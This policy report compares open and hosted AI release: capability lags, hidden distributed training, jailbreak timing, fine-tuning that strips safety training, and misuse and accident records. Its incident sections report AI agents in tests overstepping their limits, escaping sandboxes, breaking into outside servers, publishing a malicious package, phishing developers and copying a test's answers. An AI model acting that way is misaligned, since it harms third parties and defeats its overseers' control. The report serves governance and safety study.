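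AISI had little trouble with the open models' safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

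There is much less evidence about the lag in biology. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model, but this result covers one test at one date and doesn't give a lag in months.

These past lags may not predict future ones. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, so its short lag doesn't show how long open developers will take to match the newer ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

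The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so success on them doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. In a test closer to a real attack, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned the fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

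Although AI models have become more capable, Epoch and the polling company Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary crime, but such a poll provides little evidence about the chance of a rare, very large attack.

### What the lag means for an open-weight exemption

A rule that covers closed models and exempts open ones controls a dangerous ability only until an open model catches up. Suppose the federal government reviews a closed model in January and the company releases it in February. If open models lag by four to seven months in cyber ability, an open model with the same ability appears between June and September, and anyone can run it without a provider's monitoring. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy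 fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Those months are still valuable if defenders use them to find and fix weaknesses. But they are fewer than the nine in the earlier example of the NTIA's "policymaking runway", and some defenders need longer. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

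Ending the American exemption wouldn't stop this by itself, because the open models that lead these measurements come from Chinese developers such as Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Ending it would matter most when an American company is about to publish a model stronger than any available open model. In that case, the public lag doesn't indicate what the release would add, so the new model would have to be tested.

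### Hiding a training run across many sites

A developer could try to avoid a compute threshold by hiding its training run. Large runs normally use thousands of chips in one place because the chips constantly exchange data, and satellites and power companies can spot a data center of that size. Newer methods can spread a run across sites linked by ordinary internet connections, because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before averaging the results with the others.

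*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models how far a determined company could take distributed training. It assumes that each site has the computing power of at most 16 H100 chips, the limit for unregistered clusters in one proposed treaty, and a connection of 100 megabits a second. The run can last up to two years. The paper first multiplies the raw computation by an efficiency factor to account for the losses when sites average their results rarely, compress what they send and let their copies of the model diverge. It then makes a second deduction because a small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more data than is efficient.

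| Training compute after the first deduction (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Efficient training that would give an equally good model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that a company could evade the European threshold for $31 million and California's for $3.8 billion. The second figure is much less alarming given the last column, because a company that spent $3.8 billion this way would get a model no better than one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the hardware time for that efficient run costs about $15 million, and the company could do it openly because the run is well below California's threshold. The comparison is rough, since Rahman's figure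 is for buying the hardware. It may also understate the value of the hidden models, because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run, though that hardly explains training on about 50 times as much data as is efficient.

Splitting a run across sites doesn't exempt it from the European and American rules, which count total compute wherever the machines are and require the developer to report it. Hiding the sites helps only if a government is looking for them, and under existing laws a dishonest company could more easily report a false figure. The research on splitting runs matters more for proposals such as the treaty Rahman uses, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require all but the smallest clusters to be registered.

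The estimates for the largest runs are also uncertain. The biggest published model trained with this family of methods, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of 10^26. Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with up to 250 times as many, and assumes that the company has enough training text. The cost estimates are based on a wait of up to two years, so a company that wanted its model sooner would need more sites.

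Rahman rates several countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else:

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
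| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

Fifty older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times the memory, so they can hold a larger model without exceeding a limit on speed. Rahman therefore proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory that AI chips use. A company hiding a training run would then need about five times as many sites for an equally good model, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more.

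Location checks would measure how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a known server. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick response shows that the chip is nearby. Most chips already in use don't have this feature, and manufacturers can't add it to many of them later. Whistleblower rewards need no new technology, and work better as the number of sites grows because more people have to install and repair the machines. Their rating against states is low because one country's whistleblower program can't easily reach people working on another state's secret project.

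### Reused models and unreported compute

Copying from an existing model, or distillation, is much cheaper than building thousands of hidden sites. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments on how much compute it saves. In one, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute to match models trained in the ordinary way. Orca, a small model that learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Another method, in which a new model learns from an older one at first but can then surpass it, matched ordinary training in about a tenth of the steps. Pistillo and Villalobos base their proposed tenfold adjustment for distilled models on these results. But a distilled model that matches the original on a few tests may be weaker elsewhere, so the general saving could be smaller.

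They also describe an "incognito" teacher strategy, in which a company trains a model above the threshold, keeps it internal, and distills it into a smaller model below the threshold that it can sell. This works best if regulators look only at products, which is another reason for regulation to cover internal use.

Their other proposed definition would cover a distilled model whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, however small the student. This is simpler than a tenfold adjustment and would stop the incognito strategy, provided regulators learn about the teacher. But it would also cover a class project that fine-tunes a tiny model on a few thousand answers from GPT-5. A better definition would require both a teacher above the threshold and a student that scores close to the teacher on dangerous tasks. It would still miss models whose developers distilled a rival's model without permission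 and don't admit it.

Pistillo and Villalobos base their 15 percent rule for fine-tuning on scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's prediction error. They treat a 2 percent fall in error as the smallest they can reliably detect. If error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, a 2 percent fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute, an increase of 14.4 percent that they round up to 15. By the same formula, the European one-third rule corresponds to a 4 percent fall in error.

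Both limits are reasonable ways to find companies that are really training a new model, but a model can become far better at particular tasks while its average error barely changes. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

A company can also break the law by reporting less compute than it used. Outsiders would struggle to prove this from benchmark scores, because Epoch's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If a company used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24, its model's performance would be consistent with either number.

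Cloud companies' billing records would be better evidence, because they show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also recognize AI training from power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that this software is 95 percent accurate when customers aren't trying to fool it, but reports no systematic tests with customers who are. Billing records don't help with a company that trains in its own data centers, and a customer can split a run between several cloud providers. Chips with tamper-resistant meters would cover both cases, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become common.

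Until then, the most practical check is probably to let an outside auditor see how a company allocated its chips and interview the staff who ran the training. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this kind of access but says that audits strong enough to rule out significant deception are not currently feasible.

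## Experiments on safeguards under hosted and open release

Researchers could test whether how a model is released changes risk when capability is equal by giving one group of people the model through an app with safeguards, giving another group its weights, and comparing what the two groups manage to do. None of the experiments below made this comparison. They address parts of the question, mainly how well safeguards hold under each type of release and how much a model helps people who get past them.

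### How long hosted safeguards hold

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests up to late 2025, comes closest to a direct comparison. AISI's experts acted as attackers and timed how long it took them to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many different kinds of request it should refuse. An attack counted only if the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They found a qualifying attack for every system they tested.

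The effort needed to bypass safeguards varied widely. The experts tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading models released six months apart. They succeeded with the first in 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness could still be exploited. The second took more than seven hours and a new attack, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Safeguards on open-weight models failed very quickly, but so did those on some hosted models with weaker defenses. A hosted model that resisted biological requests for hours was often much easier to attack on other subjects.

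Hosting allows strong safeguards but doesn't guarantee them, so a law that exempts every hosted model would exempt some that are about as easy to misuse as an open one. A regulator couldn't identify those models from their capability scores either. When AISI and the security company Gray Swan compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. The developer's work on defenses seemed to matter most, so a regulator would have to test the safeguards directly.

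In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder reported that when AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. The earlier test took seven hours, but it concerned biology, where companies have generally built their strongest defenses, so the shorter time doesn't clearly show that safeguards have weakened. Automation could also make expert hours a less useful measure, since software can do some of the expert's work.

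### What repairs are worth

After the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from testing how well the final version worked. Anthropic also repaired the safeguards on its Fable 5 model after a failure. Providers can also withdraw a whole version. In April 2025 OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this reversal with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

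How much a repair helps depends on how fast it comes. In the invented example used earlier to compare triggers, the hosted model's expected harm reached the limit when its safeguards failed 5 percent of the time. Suppose someone finds and shares a new universal jailbreak every 100 days. The provider then has to fix each one in less than five days to stay below the limit. If each fix takes ten days, the safeguards fail 10 percent of the time and the expected harm is twice the limit.

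This calculation assumes that attackers try on a random day and then give up. A patient attacker who tries every day will find an opening within about 100 days, even if the provider always fixes each one in two days. Repairs work well against impulsive attackers, but to stop patient ones the provider also has to notice suspicious accounts and close them. AISI's times measure how long experts took to find an attack, so they are weak evidence of whether a provider would have caught a real attacker first.

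AISI argues that strong defenses on the leading models give society time to prepare before less protected models catch up. It calls this time an "adaptation buffer". For hacking, the lag it measured in July suggests a buffer of roughly four to seven months.

### Fine-tuning on a provider's servers

The difference between hosted and open release is smaller when users can fine-tune the hosted model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning removed safeguards from both the hosted model GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Llama-2. The paper concludes that restricting open weights leaves this weakness in place, since most commercial providers offer some form of fine-tuning.

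GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so the experiment doesn't show how well today's providers screen their customers' training data. A provider can also test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it, and keep running filters that are separate from the model. Still, AISI warns that access to fine-tuning may create weaknesses that are difficult to fix, and Tse and colleagues make the same point about hosted models. Hosted fine-tuning probably belongs between ordinary API access and open weights.

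### Safety training in open models

A developer that publishes weights can include filters with the model, but anyone who runs it can switch them off. The remaining safeguard is safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have tried methods that make this training harder to undo, with limited success. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), even the best of these methods resist only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

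Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether further training could remove the model's safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version of it to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. So it is reasonable to assume, as in the earlier example, that safety training in an open model stops almost no determined attacker.

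Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, but attackers may not need to modify a model themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. A company might fine-tune an open model on harmless customer-service conversations and find that it refuses fewer dangerous requests afterwards. Tse and colleagues cite experiments showing this effect with commonly used, benign data. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models. If that continues, the choice between hosting a model and publishing it will matter more for larger models.

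### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous information by filtering it out of the training data. Someone who later removed the model's refusals would then get less of that information from it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the data for one model unfiltered. For others, they removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8 to 9 percent of all documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that biology and no worse on unrelated tasks. The more elaborate filter took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

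The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the kind of material that had been removed from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only by methods applied after training. This is the best result so far for a language model, but 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training data. Under Europe's rule, a modifier becomes a provider after using one-third of the original training compute, which is about 600 times as much as this fine-tuning used.

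Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run costs only about $50, provided the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. To test filtering on specialized biology models, they trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins, and compared how well each predicted the effects of mutations.

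| | Smallest model (8 million parameters) to largest (3 billion) |
|---|---|
| Improvement on viral proteins, unfiltered | 0.196 |
| Improvement on viral proteins, filtered | 0.071 |
| Improvement on other proteins, unfiltered | 0.232 |
| Improvement on other proteins, filtered | 0.231 |

The numbers are changes in the correlation between the models' predictions and laboratory measurements. Filtering removed almost two-thirds of the benefit of a larger model for viral proteins and almost none for other proteins, which is what a developer would want. But most of the effect came from a single family of viruses, and for some other families it was close to zero.

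Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 1.4 × 10^19 to 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP and cost $47 to $79. The original training took about 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.15 × 10^11), or 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so the fine-tuning used less than 0.5% as much compute. The cost rose with model size, but from a very low level. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers rather than blocking them, which seems to fit both experiments.

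Filtering can also fail without an attack. OpenAI cut several sets of biology data for gpt-oss by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that filtering works best on whole fields of technical knowledge, and less well on narrow scientific topics or on tendencies such as rudeness. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues showed that a model that never learned dangerous information may still use it if a user supplies it or a search tool finds it.

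Withholding a specialized biology tool's code may also protect less than the developer expects if the methods are published. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), researchers gave AI coding agents training resources and published descriptions of three biological tools, and asked them to build their own versions. The agents came close to the original on one tool, matched or exceeded the published results on another, and had no clear success with the third.

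### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss in an attacker's hands

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make it. In these tests, Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker had good engineers and more than a million dollars for computing, and could modify a strong model but not build one. They trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported such tests before release, though Thinking Machines described similar tests for its Inkling models in July 2026.

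The training improved the model's performance in biology considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The modified version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal test and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI had not modified R1 or the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

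The training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The team trained it on 264 practice challenges, but its score on harder ones rose only slightly, within the margin of error. It failed every attack on a simulated network unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

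OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" threshold, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The result helped OpenAI decide to publish. It is good evidence about gpt-oss but poor evidence about the more capable open models of late 2026, such as GLM-5.3.

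The test also shows that equally capable models can pose different risks. The modified gpt-oss and o3 scored similarly in several areas, but OpenAI could monitor o3's users and repair its safeguards. The scores don't measure how many more people would cause harm with gpt-oss, because nobody in the experiment tried to use either model to do anything in the physical world.

### How much models help people

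Trials with human participants come closer to that question. The largest public laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with little lab experience to use the internet either alone or with leading AI models. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AISI has also tested whether AI helps people without a scientific background write laboratory instructions.

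| Trial | Participants | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | 5.2% completed the main tasks, against 6.6% | Hosted, with safety classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at a computer | 4.2 times as accurate | Hosted, with safeguards |
| AISI | Non-experts writing instructions | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan | Frontier models |

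The 4.7 in the last result is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20 percent of the internet group had written a feasible plan, it would mean that 54 percent of the AI group had done so.

These results most likely differ because laboratory work requires more than written answers. Participants in the laboratory trial had to handle cells without contaminating them and order the right materials, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Still, the AI group got further on average. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

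Only nine people completed the main tasks, so the trial can't rule out a large effect. Its margin of error runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of completing the main ones by about a third, again with wide uncertainty. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but that could be because diligent people ask more questions. In the larger trial, heavier users weren't significantly more successful at growing cells.

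The computer trial has different weaknesses. Ten people did all the written tasks, another 47 did the programming ones, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Despite the hosted models' safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information, which may be the trial's most important finding for release routes. Models alone often did better than novices using them, so people with more practice might gain more. Both trials used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's.

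Neither trial compared hosted and open release. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen for dangerous conversations, so their AI group had something like the access an open model gives. If a third group had used the same models with the classifiers on, the trial would have measured the classifiers' effect.

It would probably have been too small, though. If the pooled estimate is right, 66 of every 1,000 novices with only the internet complete the tasks, compared with about 87 with unguarded AI, so even perfect safeguards could prevent only the extra 21. A one-sided test with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive would need nearly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. Researchers could do better by measuring progress on intermediate steps, where the effects seem larger and more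 people succeed.

The evidence on hacking in these studies comes from models working alone. That is less of a drawback than in biology, because a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. But the studies don't show how often real attackers would try, or whether defenders would stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open models as a key gap in the evidence.

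### Is it pointless to test an open model before release?

The earlier objection to the federal review, that criminals will use a different version of a model from the one testers examined, is right about tests of refusals. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues modified it, it scored above their estimate for human experts. A regulator that relied on the first score would have learned almost nothing about what an attacker could get from the same weights.

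But the second score also came from a test before release. OpenAI's experiment shows that a developer can test a maliciously modified version of a model before publishing its weights, a step that Tse and colleagues call necessary.

A more serious objection is that testers can't foresee what people will do with a model over several years. AISI spent two weeks improving the software and instructions around one leading model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points with no change to the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their test used fairly simple tools and limited training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate an open model's worst behavior rigorously.

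A pre-release test is therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If testers find that a modified version can plan a serious attack, the developer has good reason not to publish, but if they find nothing, someone may still find a way to make the model do so later. Developers can allow for this by setting the limit for publishing below the score at which a model becomes unacceptable. If that score is 60 and testers expect better tools to add 10 points after release, the limit should be 50 or lower.

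The margin helps only if a bad result would stop the release. OpenAI designed its test, ran most of it and judged the results itself, so a law could reasonably require an outside check. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer changes how it releases a model, so a test of a hosted model with its safeguards on would not be enough for a later release of its weights.

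## Records of misuse and accidents by release route

Laboratory tests can show that people could misuse a model, but not how often they do. Public records from 2025 and 2026 give some idea, although most come from the companies whose models were involved. For each event, we can ask whether a rule that takes effect at release would already have covered the model, and whether a rule based on compute or capability would have. Release here means giving outsiders ordinary access by any route, and the compute threshold is Europe's 10^25 FLOP unless the text names another.

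### Misuse of hosted and open models

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to demand money for not publishing it. In November it reported that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers split the job into tasks that looked innocent and told the model it was helping a security firm test its defenses. Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September, spent about ten days tracing it and closed the accounts.

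Claude was a public hosted product in both cases, so a rule that takes effect at release would have applied. A rule based on training compute probably would have applied too, since Epoch estimates that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic was able to end the espionage campaign because it could monitor users, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

Cases involving open models usually come to light through software that attackers leave behind. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian hacking group APT28. The malware sent written instructions to Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and ran the commands the model returned, which collected files from the infected computer. A release rule would have covered this model, but a compute rule would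 not have, because even the larger Qwen2.5-72B took only 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A capability rule probably wouldn't have covered it either, since writing such commands takes little skill.

The LAMEHUG malware queried Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service rather than a copy on the attackers' own machines, so a company could have seen the requests and blocked them even though the model's weights were public.

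A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site. Counts of open-model misuse can therefore include false alarms as well as miss many real cases.

### Distillation and theft

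In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many could have looked like those of busy customers. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

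A rule based on how a model is released would have covered Claude, and a rule based on training compute probably would have too, but the compute rule might not cover models copied from Claude. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were each trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law. That law doesn't count the compute used to train the original model toward a copy's total. Outsiders can't tell how much of either model's ability came from Claude.

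Publicly confirmed thefts of a leading model's weights are hard to find. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but he had copied documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, not weights. Confirmed cases may be rare because the labs' security is good, or because the labs haven't noticed a theft or have kept quiet about one. If someone stole a model before its release, a rule triggered by release would not yet have applied to it.

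### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The best-documented accident began inside OpenAI. According to its technical report, the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet.

In May, agents in training runs found they could leave each other notes in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. One note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In late June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The store broke down on July 4. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed hacking tests on July 7, and the next day agents reached the public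 internet through a different flaw.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They used flaws in Hugging Face's software, and passwords and access tokens left exposed online, to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

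OpenAI attributes most of this to an internal research model that it never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 to selected partners on June 26, so a release rule would have applied to GPT-5.6 but not to the research model. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests its training compute was more than 10^25 FLOP. It is harder to guess whether it exceeded California's threshold of 10^26, since Epoch's speculative estimate for the earlier GPT-5 was 6.6 × 10^25.

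A thief could also use weaknesses like these. On July 19, agents from another unreleased OpenAI model gained full control of a group of machines in the company's research network and obtained tokens for the service that stores its secrets.

### One contractor's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that three models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, built the tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

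- Claude Opus 4.7 looked for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it realized that the target was real.

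Anthropic later found a case that the first search had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked outside systems in January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents occurred in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, and the company never meant to release the research model generally, according to Axios.

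Three other developers had similar accidents in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) says one of its models, which it doesn't name, exploited a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents to May, although Anthropic dates some of its own to other months.

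In its statement to CBS News, Meta referred only to "one of our models". The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model in a letter as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta (2026) released on July 9 after rating its loss-of-control capabilities "moderate or lower". If the May date is right, the model had broken into another company about two months before its release. Constantin reports that Irregular told the developers about the break-in in late July, so Meta probably didn't know about it when it published the rating.

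Giving a model to a contractor for testing is a kind of outside access, but California's definition of deployment excludes access mainly for evaluation. A release rule with the same exclusion wouldn't have applied to any of these models until later.

Anthropic first described its cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Better isolation would have prevented the original accidents, but a reckless model might also cause trouble where it is supposed to have internet access.

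### Accidents with released models

In late July, AISI ran tests in which agents had internet access, so they could download tools as a real attacker would. On July 28 the institute noticed data leaving one of its machines through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and stopped the tests.

OpenAI says AISI identified 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online personas and sent phishing emails to real developers. AISI found that no harm had resulted. Both companies had already released these models in some form, but AISI had disabled the filters that ordinary customers get.

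Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much less when Frontier Security, an American startup, tested its defensive skills. The model found a gap in the sandbox. According to Forkast, it copied the test's public repository from GitHub and read the answers, without trying to attack anyone. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

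The Next Web (2026) reports that Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, called Kimi "a very good hacking model" because anyone can use it without guardrails. The test is weak evidence for his claim, since downloading a public answer file isn't hacking. Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest leading models in the two governments' preliminary tests.

### The tally

| Event | Had the developer released the model? | Would a release rule have applied? | Would a compute or capability rule have applied? |
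|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code | Yes, hosted | Yes | Probably |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Yes, hosted | Yes | Probably |
| LAMEHUG malware (Qwen2.5-Coder) | Yes, open | Yes | Probably not |
| Distillation of Claude | Yes, hosted | Yes | Probably to Claude, perhaps not to the copies |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | No | No | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apparently not | No | Probably |
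| Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI | Apparently not | No | Probably |
| Anthropic's research model | No | No | Probably |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Apparently not | No | Probably |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Not disclosed | Unclear | Probably |
| Google's Gemini | Not disclosed | Unclear | Probably |
| OpenAI's research model and Hugging Face | No | No | Probably |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests | Yes, hosted | Yes | Probably |
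| Kimi K3 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

A release rule would have applied in six of the 14 cases, and a compute or capability rule would probably have applied in 12. A rule limited to open weights would have applied in at most two, LAMEHUG and Kimi K3. Entries marked "probably" in the last column are inferred from the developers' size and their models' abilities, because the developers haven't published training compute for most of these models.

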